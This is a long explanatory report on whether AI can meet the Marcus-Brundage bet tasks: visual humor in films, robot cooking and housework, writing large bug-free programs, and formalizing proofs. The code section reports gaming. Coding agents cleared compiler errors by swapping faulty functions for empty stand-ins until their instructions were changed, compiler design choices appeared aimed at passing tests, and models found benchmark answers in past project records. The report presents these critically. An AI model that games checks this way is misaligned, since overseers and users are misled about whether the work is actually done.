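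*v-Hub* (2025) introduced a test that gives models hardly any transcript to rely on. It combines material from Charlie Chaplin's silent films with short, funny user-posted online videos, chosen because the humor is mainly visual. A later account of the same benchmark, *v-HUB* (Shi, 2026), reports that models struggle to understand the humor from visual cues alone and that adding sound helps. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) surveys research on humor in still images, covering memes, comics and visual sarcasm, but leaves out research focused on video.

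Explaining a clip that someone has picked out as funny is easier than knowing when to laugh during a film. An AI system would have to notice the jokes itself, including any that depend on a remark from an hour earlier, and recognize that a solemn funeral scene isn't meant to be funny. Researchers could test this by recording where a cinema audience laughs and asking the system to mark the same moments without hearing the audience. There seems to be no published test of this kind on full-length films.

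### Summaries and new releases

There also seems to be no published test of whether a model can summarize a film without spoiling it. A summary can be accurate and still give away a twist, for example by mentioning the "apparent death" of a character who fakes his death. To avoid this, the model has to track what a first-time viewer believes at each point, as well as what is really happening.

There is also little evidence on invented events. With frames and subtitles, Qwen3.6 contradicted about 17% of the points on Shaar and colleagues' lists, a high error rate. But their scoring checks an answer only against the listed points, so a model could add a scene that never happened without lowering its score, as long as the scene didn't contradict any of them.

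No public test appears to have used newly released mainstream films under the terms of the bet. Shaar and colleagues chose recent films to reduce contamination, but people had discussed the oldest of them online for about three years before the study appeared. Apart from one study of open models, the evidence on motives and twists therefore comes from older films or shorter videos. On those tests, models follow much of the story but do clearly worse than people.

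Copyright helps explain why researchers rarely use new films. Bamman and colleagues searched old copyright records for popular films they could safely share, and Zaranis and colleagues chose films in the public domain. Shaar and colleagues don't distribute their films, and ask other researchers to obtain them legally. The judges of the bet don't need to publish a dataset, so they could show a system a film in the week it opens, taking the same precautions as with a new novel.

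## Can a robot cook or keep house in a home it has never seen?

Marcus's kitchen task requires a machine to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. To fry two eggs in a stranger's home, for example, a robot must find the pan, which may be in the oven or at the bottom of a stack, and work out which knob controls which burner. It must crack the eggs without crushing them, lift a hot pan and wipe up with a wet cloth. It must also judge when the eggs are done, which depends on the stove and on who will eat them. If an egg lands on the floor, the robot should clean it up and carry on. It must keep people safe throughout and turn the burner off at the end.

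Researchers have tested robots on cooking much less than on tidying. But clearing dishes into a sink requires several of the same abilities as cooking, such as finding things, gripping them and recovering from a slip, so tests of housework are useful evidence about cooking too.

### Why physical skill is hard to automate

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had far longer to refine sight and movement than abstract reasoning. People cross a cluttered room without conscious effort, so they underestimate how much work their brains do.

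This explains why engineers can't easily write down rules for moving a hand. A machine might still learn to do it from enough examples, as language models learned grammar without anyone programming the rules.

Robots are hard to train for these tasks because there are few examples to learn from. Language models can learn from the vast amount of text online, which is already in the form they have to produce. A cooking video shows a hand turning a pancake but not how hard the fingers grip, and a robot's arm has different joints from a person's. Developers therefore rely heavily on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each hour of this data takes at least an hour of someone's work.

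The datasets are small by human standards. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence, which collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. The organizers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, bought more than 1,200 hours of teleoperated demonstrations, and their 2026 dataset has about 1,950 hours. A person awake for 16 hours a day lives through 1,950 hours in about four months.

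There may be cheaper ways to collect data. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) presents models trained on recordings made with a handheld gripper instead of a complete robot. The models could run on several different robots, and the paper reports better results than π0.5 in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects.

### How a robot model turns pictures into movements

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which is a multimodal model that produces movements as well as words. A robot that uses it clears a table roughly like this:

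1. The model receives images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink".
2. It generates a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the plate".
3. From the images and that description, it predicts a short run of targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, at a rate of 50 per second.
4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets, and the model starts again with new images.

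In terms of probability, the model splits the problem in two:

P(movements and step | images, instruction) = P(movements | images, step) × P(step | images, instruction)

Web pages and spoken instructions help the model choose a sensible next step, while recordings of other robots help it grip a plate.

Developers start with a model that already relates pictures to text, then train it on the recordings of teleoperated robots. This training makes the model more likely to produce the movements the operator made at each recorded moment. Only 2.4% of the examples in π0.5's first phase of training showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots, captioned web images and similar sources. When Black and colleagues left out the recordings of other robots, the model did much worse.

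A robot that learns only by imitation has no example of how to pick up a dropped spoon if the human operators it learned from never dropped one. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, found that a single failed grasp ended many of their simulated robot's attempts, and that the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries.

A model can also learn to repeat what robots did in its training data instead of following instructions. In the training data for π0.7, Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, robots put trash in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) told models to do the reverse, putting trash in the dish bin and dishes in the trash bin. Earlier models struggled to follow this instruction, and π0.7 did much better.

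### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested robots running π0.5 in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. A person gave one general instruction, and the model chose the steps. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each home and report that the robots succeeded consistently. However, their score gives partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink earns about 50%, and the average doesn't show how often a robot finished the whole task. The robots were also slow, taking two to five minutes on many of the tasks even though they had to move only a few objects.

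An experiment in mock homes bears on Marcus's long tail argument. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, and performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. For these simple chores, more varied data largely removed the disadvantage of an unfamiliar room, as a defender of scaling would expect, but cooking a whole meal involves many more kinds of object and ways to go wrong.

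Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. They ran 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, and measured the share of instructions that the robot carried out correctly. π0.7 scored high, and well above the two previous models. But a person had already divided each job into steps, which is a good part of what a cook has to do.

A robot may need coaching to use an unfamiliar appliance. The robot data for π0.7 didn't include loading an air fryer, and Ai and colleagues say that just asking the robot to cook a sweet potato would not work. It succeeded when a person gave it step-by-step instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. This is an easy way to teach a robot, but someone still has to teach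 it each dish or appliance like this, and a robot cooking in an arbitrary kitchen wouldn't have a coach.

π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60% to 80% of the time on unseen tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. At the lower rates, a robot making a breakfast that required three unfamiliar tasks would finish it 22% to 51% of the time, assuming the chances of success were independent. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large and varied that they can't say definitively which tasks the model has never seen, so some "unseen" tasks may have been in the training data. The company also tested its own models, so independent trials in other people's homes would be more convincing.

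### Company videos and robots on sale

Other companies have shown robots doing more impressive chores, but have often given less information about failures. In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a vision-language-action model based on Gemini 2.0, with videos of robot arms folding paper and packing a lunch. Its technical report also gave success rates, mostly for arms fixed to laboratory tables. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, released a video in February 2025 of two of them putting away groceries they had not handled before. In September, it released a video of a robot loading a dishwasher.

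A video like this is good evidence that a robot did the task at least once, but it can't show how many attempts came before or how carefully the company arranged the kitchen.

It may also be unclear whether a person or the AI is controlling the robot. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot priced at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. For chores that NEO could not do alone, 1X offered to have an employee guide it remotely. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot before its launch, a human operator controlled it during the chores, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. Recordings of such chores can help train a later model, but a chore done by remote control is not evidence of what the AI can do.

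### The BEHAVIOR competition

Competitions allow fairer comparisons because every team faces the same tasks. In the 2023 HomeRobot challenge, robots had to find an object in a simulated home and move it somewhere else. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) reports that 61 teams took part in the simulation phase and the best succeeded 10.8% of the time.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is harder. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced the benchmark it uses, with 100 simulated household activities, and a later version has 1,000. The competition used 50 of these activities in 2025 and 100 in 2026, ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A simulated two-armed robot on wheels has to complete each activity within 1.5 times the average time human operators took. The human demonstrations averaged just under six minutes.

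An attempt counts as a full success only if every condition in the goal holds. Teams also receive a Q-score, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* describes as the fraction of the goal the robot satisfied. An attempt that puts away three of four cups might get a Q-score of 0.75 but would not count as a full success.

The Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won in 2025 with full success in 12.4% of attempts. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026, which reached 41.2%. The system predicts how the scene will change along with the robot's movements. A separate program estimates how far the task has progressed, because a kitchen can look much the same at two different stages, such as before and after the robot has salted a pot of soup.

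*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents another system, which its developers ran ten times on each of the 100 tasks. It succeeded at least once on 88 tasks, and on those it completed 454 of 880 attempts, or about 52%, so its main problem was inconsistency on tasks it could sometimes do.

| System | Full success | Q-score | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 | 12.4% | 0.260 | Official private test, 50 tasks |
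| He and colleagues, 2026 | 41.2% | 0.615 | Official private test, 100 tasks |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 2026 | 45.4% | 0.641 | Developers' own test, 100 tasks |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 | 27.3% | 0.446 | Developers' own test, 100 tasks |

The two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 competition had 50 new tasks and a tighter time limit. But on the 50 tasks that both competitions shared, Larchenko and colleagues, who had won in 2025 as the Robot Learning Collective, raised their model's Q-score from 0.260 to 0.371 despite the tighter limit. They attribute this to longer training, more varied demonstrations and improvements to the model.

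These results, however, are weak evidence of how well a robot would work in a stranger's kitchen. Each team could train on 200 demonstrations of every task, and the 2026 competition used only seven houses. The cooking tasks are also easier to pass than they sound. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) points out that in one of them, bacon counts as cooked once its temperature passes a threshold, even if it later burns, and that the robot doesn't have to turn the stove off.

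### A general model as the cook

Robot models such as π0.7 learn from thousands of recorded movements. In 2026 several teams instead let GPT-6 Astra control a robot through a harness. In Larchenko and colleagues' version, Astra receives camera images with depth measurements and writes short programs. A program might move the gripper to a certain position and close it, while an ordinary controller works out the joint movements.

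Astra practiced each task in simulation beforehand. It could save the scene before a difficult step and restore it to try again, and it wrote notes for later attempts. On 14 difficult tasks, it averaged a Q-score of 0.639, while the team's vision-language-action model averaged 0.108. The gap is large, although the comparison favors Astra because the team had picked tasks on which the other model was weak and, in most cases, on which Astra had already done better. On the brisket-cooking task, Astra scored 0.33 and 1.0 in two kitchen layouts it hadn't practiced in, and the other model averaged 0.07.

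Time and money are the main drawbacks. Astra's attempts took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars each. In another system, mentioned by He and colleagues, Astra attempted all 100 tasks once and completed 37%. Preparing for and attempting each task used more than 70 million tokens on average. At about a dollar per million tokens, the rule of thumb in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, that is about $70 per chore.

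In most of these simulations the world stops while the model is working out what to do, and a real pan keeps getting hotter. The researchers behind *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* therefore built a simulated apartment in which time continues to pass. They gave Astra ordinary requests, such as making breakfast, without any demonstrations. The failures they describe match several of the abilities that a cook needs:

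- **Judging doneness.** Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner when an egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and by the time the robot had turned the burner off, about 90 seconds after the egg had set, the egg had charred.
- **Using an unfamiliar kitchen.** The robot held a refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked its other arm from the bacon. When it let go to reach inside, the door swung shut.
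- **Recovering from a mistake.** It kept pushing the handle of a running tap instead of turning it, until the sink overflowed.
- **Keeping the home safe and in order.** It left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table.

The researchers chose these episodes as illustrations, so they don't show how often Astra fails. Checking only the final scene isn't enough, because it would have missed the problem with the refrigerator door, which was closed by the end of the episode.

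The same study tested Astra on eight real robots. Astra received written guidance from a person but no demonstrations. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged each result. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, 2 of 4 attempts to fold cloth with one robot arm, and 9 of 23 navigation and search attempts with a mobile robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Cooking requires handling rigid objects, but also dough, raw meat and lids that have to fit. On a humanoid robot, Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single attempt to handle an object took more than an hour.

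### The dishwasher, the coffee and the forecasts

No published test seems to show a robot meeting the dishwasher condition in Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer, which required near-human speed and an error rate below 1%. π0.7's best success rates are above 90% on tasks it had trained on, which could still mean several failures in a hundred. Ten successful trials would be too few to show an error rate below 1%. A convincing test would need roughly 300 dishes in a row without an error, because a robot that mishandled 1% of dishes would have only about a 5% chance of doing that (0.99 to the power of 300).

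There also seems to be no published attempt at the full coffee test in a stranger's home, though parts of it look feasible. π0.7 can operate an espresso machine, which was in its training data, and it can press the plunger of a French press, for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data. Larchenko and colleagues trained two versions of their model specifically to set up a coffee station in the BEHAVIOR simulation, but these averaged Q-scores of only 0.27 and 0.37.

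In 2024 Marcus doubted that AI would be able to clean unfamiliar homes, or make coffee or breakfast in random kitchens, by the end of 2025. On the published evidence, he was right about coffee and breakfast. His forecast about cleaning is harder to judge. π0.5 had tidied rooms in three unfamiliar homes by then, but putting away dishes and laundry is a small part of cleaning a house.

In a study published in 2023, Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about automating 17 kinds of housework and care. On average, the experts expected that 39% of the time people spend on such a task could be automated within ten years. Their estimates ranged from 21% for physical childcare to 59% for grocery shopping.

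It is too early to call this forecast wrong, because its ten years run until about 2033. Progress in robotics since 2023 makes it look more plausible for tidying than it did at the time. But "automatable" is a looser standard than "automated", and some of the forecast could come true without a capable robot. For example, ordering groceries online saves a trip to the shop.

### Does the kitchen task test hardware or intelligence?

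A cooking robot may fail because its fingers are clumsy or its motors are weak, not because it lacks intelligence. Similarly, a person who can't use their hands may know exactly how to make an omelette. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet partly to avoid this problem. Roboticists often reply that the main limits are perception and control, and that existing machines could do far more with better software.

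One way to test this reply is to keep the robot the same and change what controls it. In BEHAVIOR, human operators completed all 100 tasks with the simulated robot, so its body was adequate for them. The AI systems in the table above completed fewer than half of their attempts with a simulated body of this kind. The comparison is imperfect because the dataset contains only successful demonstrations, so it doesn't show how often the operators failed.

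Changing only the software also makes a large difference. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, a version of π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time on its own. Success rose to 25.8% when Astra reviewed and corrected its proposed movements, and to 54.2% when Astra could also use notes from earlier demonstrations.

Another experiment supports the objection. Ai and colleagues asked ten experienced teleoperators to fold a shirt with a heavy pair of robot arms that none of them had used for folding. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model π0.7, which had no folding data from those arms, succeeded 80% of the time. Since the model failed about as often as skilled people using the same machine, its failures are poor evidence that it lacks intelligence. The operators would probably have improved with practice, though, so some of their failures may reflect unfamiliarity rather than the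 limits of the arms.

Simulations also leave out many of the ways real hardware fails. In tests of Astra on real robots, an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers, and finger joints stalled during repeated grasps. With one robot arm, Astra could not put a flower in a vase because the wrist camera couldn't show the vase's opening. On a robot with two arms, Astra moved the free arm until its camera showed the opening, and the flower went in. The extra arm was a hardware advantage, but using it this way was clever.

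Hardware limits what a robot cook can do, but it doesn't explain most of the failures in simulation. Simulated motors never overheat, and people have shown that the robot's body can do the job. The charred egg is a different case, because Astra made the right decision too late. Whether slowness counts as a lack of intelligence is debatable, but a cook has to keep up with the food. A fair kitchen test would first have a practiced teleoperator cook the meal with the same robot in the same kitchen, then compare the AI's cooking with that person's.

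## Can AI write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description?

To pass the code task, an AI must reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or a conversation with a non-expert. Code assembled from libraries doesn't count. After publishing the bet, Marcus and Brundage clarified two of their other tasks but not this one, which needs clarifying at least as much.

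Suppose the secretary of a village hall asks for a website where members can reserve a room, pay online and get a reminder the day before. She doesn't say what should happen if two people book the same room in the same second. If the site accepts both bookings, most people would call that a bug, even though the site does everything she asked for. A judge therefore needs a standard beyond the description. The system also has to notice such gaps and ask about them, because a non-expert won't think to mention them.

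The other conditions are ambiguous too. A system could reach 10,000 lines by writing the same function many times, so the job has to need that much code. Nearly all programmers use libraries for things like dates and payments. Marcus presumably wants to exclude programs that rely on libraries for their main functions, but he doesn't say how much library code is allowed.

A question on the prediction market Manifold, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, relaxes two of the conditions. Its creator thinks "bug-free" is silly and untestable, and will accept a program with no more bugs than a human's version. The program may also use libraries as much as human programmers normally do. Traders have put the chance of an AI doing this by the end of 2029 at 80%.

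### How likely is a program with no bugs?

If each line has the same small chance *d* of containing a bug, and the bugs are independent, then for a program of *n* lines:

P(no bugs) = (1 − *d*)^*n*

At an average of one bug per 1,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having no bugs. An even chance requires an average of one bug per 14,400 lines, and a 90% chance requires one per 95,000. These figures assume that bugs occur independently. Real bugs tend to cluster in the difficult parts of a program, so somewhat more programs would be bug-free at the same average rate.

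Skilled people don't usually come close to these rates. One example is Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that the last version written in the programming language Zig had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and at least 128 bugs that the next version fixes. That is about one known bug per 4,200 lines, even though his team checked for memory errors after every change and ran random tests around the clock.

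The figure is rough. Some of the 128 bugs may be in Bun's C++ code, which would lower the rate for the Zig code, but there are surely other bugs that nobody has found. The team may also have used AI for some of the later code, although Sumner wrote the first version before language models could help.

Widely used commercial software has the same problem. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes random tests of ptxas, Nvidia's compiler for its graphics chips. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can run. In three days the tests produced 40 programs that ptxas translated wrongly, and a week later the total was about 80, though some probably share a cause.

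Taken literally, the code task requires something that human experts rarely manage, but the bet seems to group it with tasks that need only expert ability. The softer standard, no more bugs than a good programmer would leave, fits that grouping much better.

### Two large programs built in 2026

In early 2026, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler at Anthropic, an experiment he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A few months later, Sumner used an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to translate Bun from Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun.

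| | C compiler | Bun in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100,000 lines | About 780,000 lines |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost of running the model | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Copies of Claude at work | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Standard of correctness | Compiler test suites and GCC, an established compiler | The Zig program and its tests |
| Human supervision | A researcher who built the harness and tests | Bun's creator, who monitored the work and read much of the code |

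Carlini's harness ran each copy of Claude in a loop. The copy chose a task, wrote a small file so that no other copy would take it, and added its finished code to the shared program. This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. When the copies tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the Linux files and Claude's compiler the rest. If Linux failed to run, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, so each copy could look for bugs in a different group of files.

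Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. For each of 1,448 files, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. None of the code worked at first, and the agents had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors. At one stage they did so by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed their instructions. They then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite, which makes more than a million checks, passed on all six platforms.

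Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found in July that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than the latest official release. This supports Sumner's claim that the code is in real use, but it is little evidence of how many bugs remain.

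Neither program began as a plain description from a non-expert. This is clearer for Bun, because the old program already defined everything the new one should do. It is as if the secretary in the village hall example already had a working website and wanted it rewritten in another programming language.

The compiler comes closer to being built from a plain description, because Carlini wrote a short brief and did not explain how to carry out most of it. But the brief asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, which makes GCC's behavior part of the specification. Carlini also spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback for the agents, which the hall secretary couldn't have done.

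The compiler also does best on the library condition. It depends only on Rust's standard library, and the agents had no internet access. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, argues that code from GCC and another compiler project, LLVM, was clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of it. Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself. But his argument suggests that a program with few well-known predecessors would be a harder test.

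A smaller project is closer to Marcus's 10,000 lines. Willison reports that one agent, directed by a skilled engineer, wrote a basic web browser in 20,000 lines of Rust in three days. It displayed his blog almost correctly, but one image was missing.

### The bugs that turned up later

Claude's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including a notoriously demanding one for GCC. It could compile Linux and the video game Doom. Carlini also lists serious limitations. The compiler relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that step was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were still buggy. New features and repairs often broke things that had worked, which is the trouble Marcus described in his letter to Musk.

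Lattner thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests and predicted that the compiler would not generalize well beyond them. Regehr (2026), a computer scientist whose research group builds random testing tools for compilers, tested this prediction fairly directly. In earlier trials with two of his group's tools, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr ran the second tool, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the fault.

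After 11 repairs, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new programs from each tool. This gives 95% confidence that it mistranslates fewer than about 1 in 67,000 programs of the same kind. If its design had been hopelessly tied to the original tests, 11 small repairs would not have been enough. Lattner was right that the tests had missed basic errors, but the compiler was easier to fix than his account suggests.

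Regehr is still not very impressed with the compiler's quality. Most of the 11 bugs were mistakes one would expect from someone who had not read the C standard closely, such as mixing up signed and unsigned numbers, and he doesn't think his group ever found bugs like these in GCC. He is sure more bugs remain in parts of C his tools don't cover. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* found that the compiler also accepts some programs with incompatible types that GCC rejects. Tests that use only valid programs can't reveal this fault.

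Sumner reports 19 new bugs in the Rust version of Bun, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked the result of an operation also carried out the operation. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the operation happened only in the version that developers use for testing.

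Putting these counts into the formula gives some idea of how far each program is from the standard:

| Program | Known bugs | Lines per known bug | Chance that 10,000 such lines have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun in Zig | 128 | 4,200 | 9% |
| Claude's C compiler | 11 | 9,100 | 33% |
| Bun in Rust, new bugs only | 19 | 41,000 | 78% |

The table can't show which program is best, because people looked for different kinds of bugs in each. One tool found all 11 of the compiler's bugs, and the 19 in Bun exclude any that the agents copied from the Zig version, which happened at least once. Undiscovered bugs would lower all the chances in the last column, and none of the programs reaches the 90% mark even on these favorable counts.

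### Why passing the tests isn't enough

Carlini warns that when an AI works alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done. Audits of two popular coding benchmarks show how large the gap between passing tests and being correct can be, even for small changes to a program.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each one, the model receives an issue report and the project's code, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. They did not review the other 362 problems.

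Many of the faulty tests reject correct work. One looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A model can pass such a test if the original solution was in its training data, and OpenAI found signs of this contamination in every leading model it examined. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included details from the project's release notes that were not in the description.

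OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests accept incomplete work. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and an automated review found the same in 4.1%. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also found the answers in the projects' records of past changes.

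These faults make it hard to say how good the newest models are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 74.1% on DeepSWE and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, both newer coding benchmarks. If those benchmarks have similar problems, some of the failures may not be the model's fault, and some of the successes may not be real.

### Programs with a proof

A formal proof is a stricter way than testing to show that a program is correct. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, wrote a computer-checked proof that the instructions it produces do what the original program specifies. Regehr once tested CompCert, GCC and Clang on a million random programs and found one bug in GCC and none in CompCert. A second million a few weeks later exposed no bugs in any of the three, so that run did not distinguish the proved compiler from the others. The proof still gives a stronger guarantee,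 because it covers every program to which it applies and not only those tested.

Rust provides a limited guarantee of this sort. Its compiler rejects certain memory errors everywhere except in sections the programmer has marked unsafe, which make up about 4% of Bun's Rust code. The compiler can't check whether the program does what the user wanted.

If an AI delivered a full proof with its code, a judge could check the claim that the code was "bug-free", much as in Marcus's task on mathematical proofs. But the proof would only show that the code matches a formal specification. Someone would have to write that specification from the hall secretary's description, and she couldn't read it to check that it matched what she meant. If the specification left out a rule against double bookings, the website could still accept them even though its code had been proved correct.

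### How close do these programs come?

Both large programs are far longer than 10,000 lines, and each cost well under the $1 million of computing power that Marcus and Brundage allow per task. Neither program is bug-free, so neither passes the test as literally worded.

Under the softer standard, the answer depends on which human the AI has to match. Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months, but Carlini says the quality of its code is nowhere near an expert's. Bun may already be better than the version people wrote, since 128 known bugs are gone and the 19 new ones have been fixed. But some of that improvement came from work the team did after the translation, and improving an existing program is easier than writing a new one.

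There is less evidence about whether AI can do this reliably. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.6 was the first whose compiler could handle large real programs. He tried hard to fix that compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. One good compiler and one good translation don't show how often the same method would fail on other projects.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about non-expert users. OpenAI says that Astra can build and host websites, apps and games directly from a prompt, and that it asks questions when the answer could change the result. The hall secretary's request needs both abilities, but the company doesn't say how long such programs are or how many bugs they contain. A proper test would give an AI and professional developers the same descriptions from non-programmers and let both ask questions. People who don't know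 who wrote each program would then use the finished programs for a few weeks and report what goes wrong.

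## Can AI turn published mathematical proofs into machine-checkable form?

In the proofs task, an AI must convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can verify. Mathematicians call the result a formal proof, and they call the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into this form autoformalization. The task should be easier to judge than the code task because a proof checker verifies every step, but the checker can't verify that the formal theorem means the same as the original.

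### One small proof in words and in Lean

Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof in words is short: if the numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. Here is a version in Lean, the language that most recent projects use:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
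  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if a and b are each twice some natural number, then a + b is twice some natural number k. The rest is the proof. The two `obtain` lines introduce m and n. The last line gives m + n as the value of k, and `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, confirms that it works. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks the completed proof.

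If the translator had left out the last `2 *`, the theorem would claim only that a + b equals some number k, which is trivially true. Lean would accept a proof of it, and someone who only looked for error messages would think the translation had succeeded.

Research papers are much harder to translate than this example. They leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in, and the translator has to reconstruct each one. They also cite earlier theorems, and if one is missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, someone has to formalize it too, along with any missing results it depends on. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. The Lean version that Anthropic released in September 2026 has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, largely because it had to supply mathematics that Wiles could cite.

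### The 20-paper criterion

The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the structure of the proofs task, which Davis had originally framed. After Litt and Davis discussed it, Marcus and Brundage added a footnote to their bet. The AI will be given 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must succeed on all of them. The papers may quote only theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to such libraries within N additional pages of reading. The footnote gives N as "TBA".

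The footnote mostly solves the problem of missing libraries, and it means the task gets easier as libraries grow. But it doesn't specify whether a library must have existed when the two men made the bet or only when the judges run the test. This matters because AI systems now write formal mathematics so quickly that the libraries of 2027 may be many times larger than those of 2024.

### From volunteer teams to AI agents

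Formalizing a major theorem used to take a team. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) lists several such projects, including those on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and a result Terence Tao proved with three colleagues. All of the projects needed volunteers to fill in the details. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a similar project on Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 and expected it to take years.

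Early attempts to automate this work covered only small pieces of mathematics. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model could correctly translate about a quarter of a set of competition problem statements, without their proofs. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its system Gauss had formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, in about 25,000 lines of Lean. People had given it an outline and expert guidance. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, wrote Lean proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was solving problems rather than translating published proofs.

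Progress was much faster in 2026. A January paper by Josef Urban, cited in *EconCSLib* (2026), describes 130,000 lines of formal topology written in two weeks. By June, *Beyond the Library* (2026) had presented formal proofs of the main theorems of seven research papers, five of them from a leading conference on the theory of computing. Only two of the seven were complete in the strict sense. The others took some results from earlier papers as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

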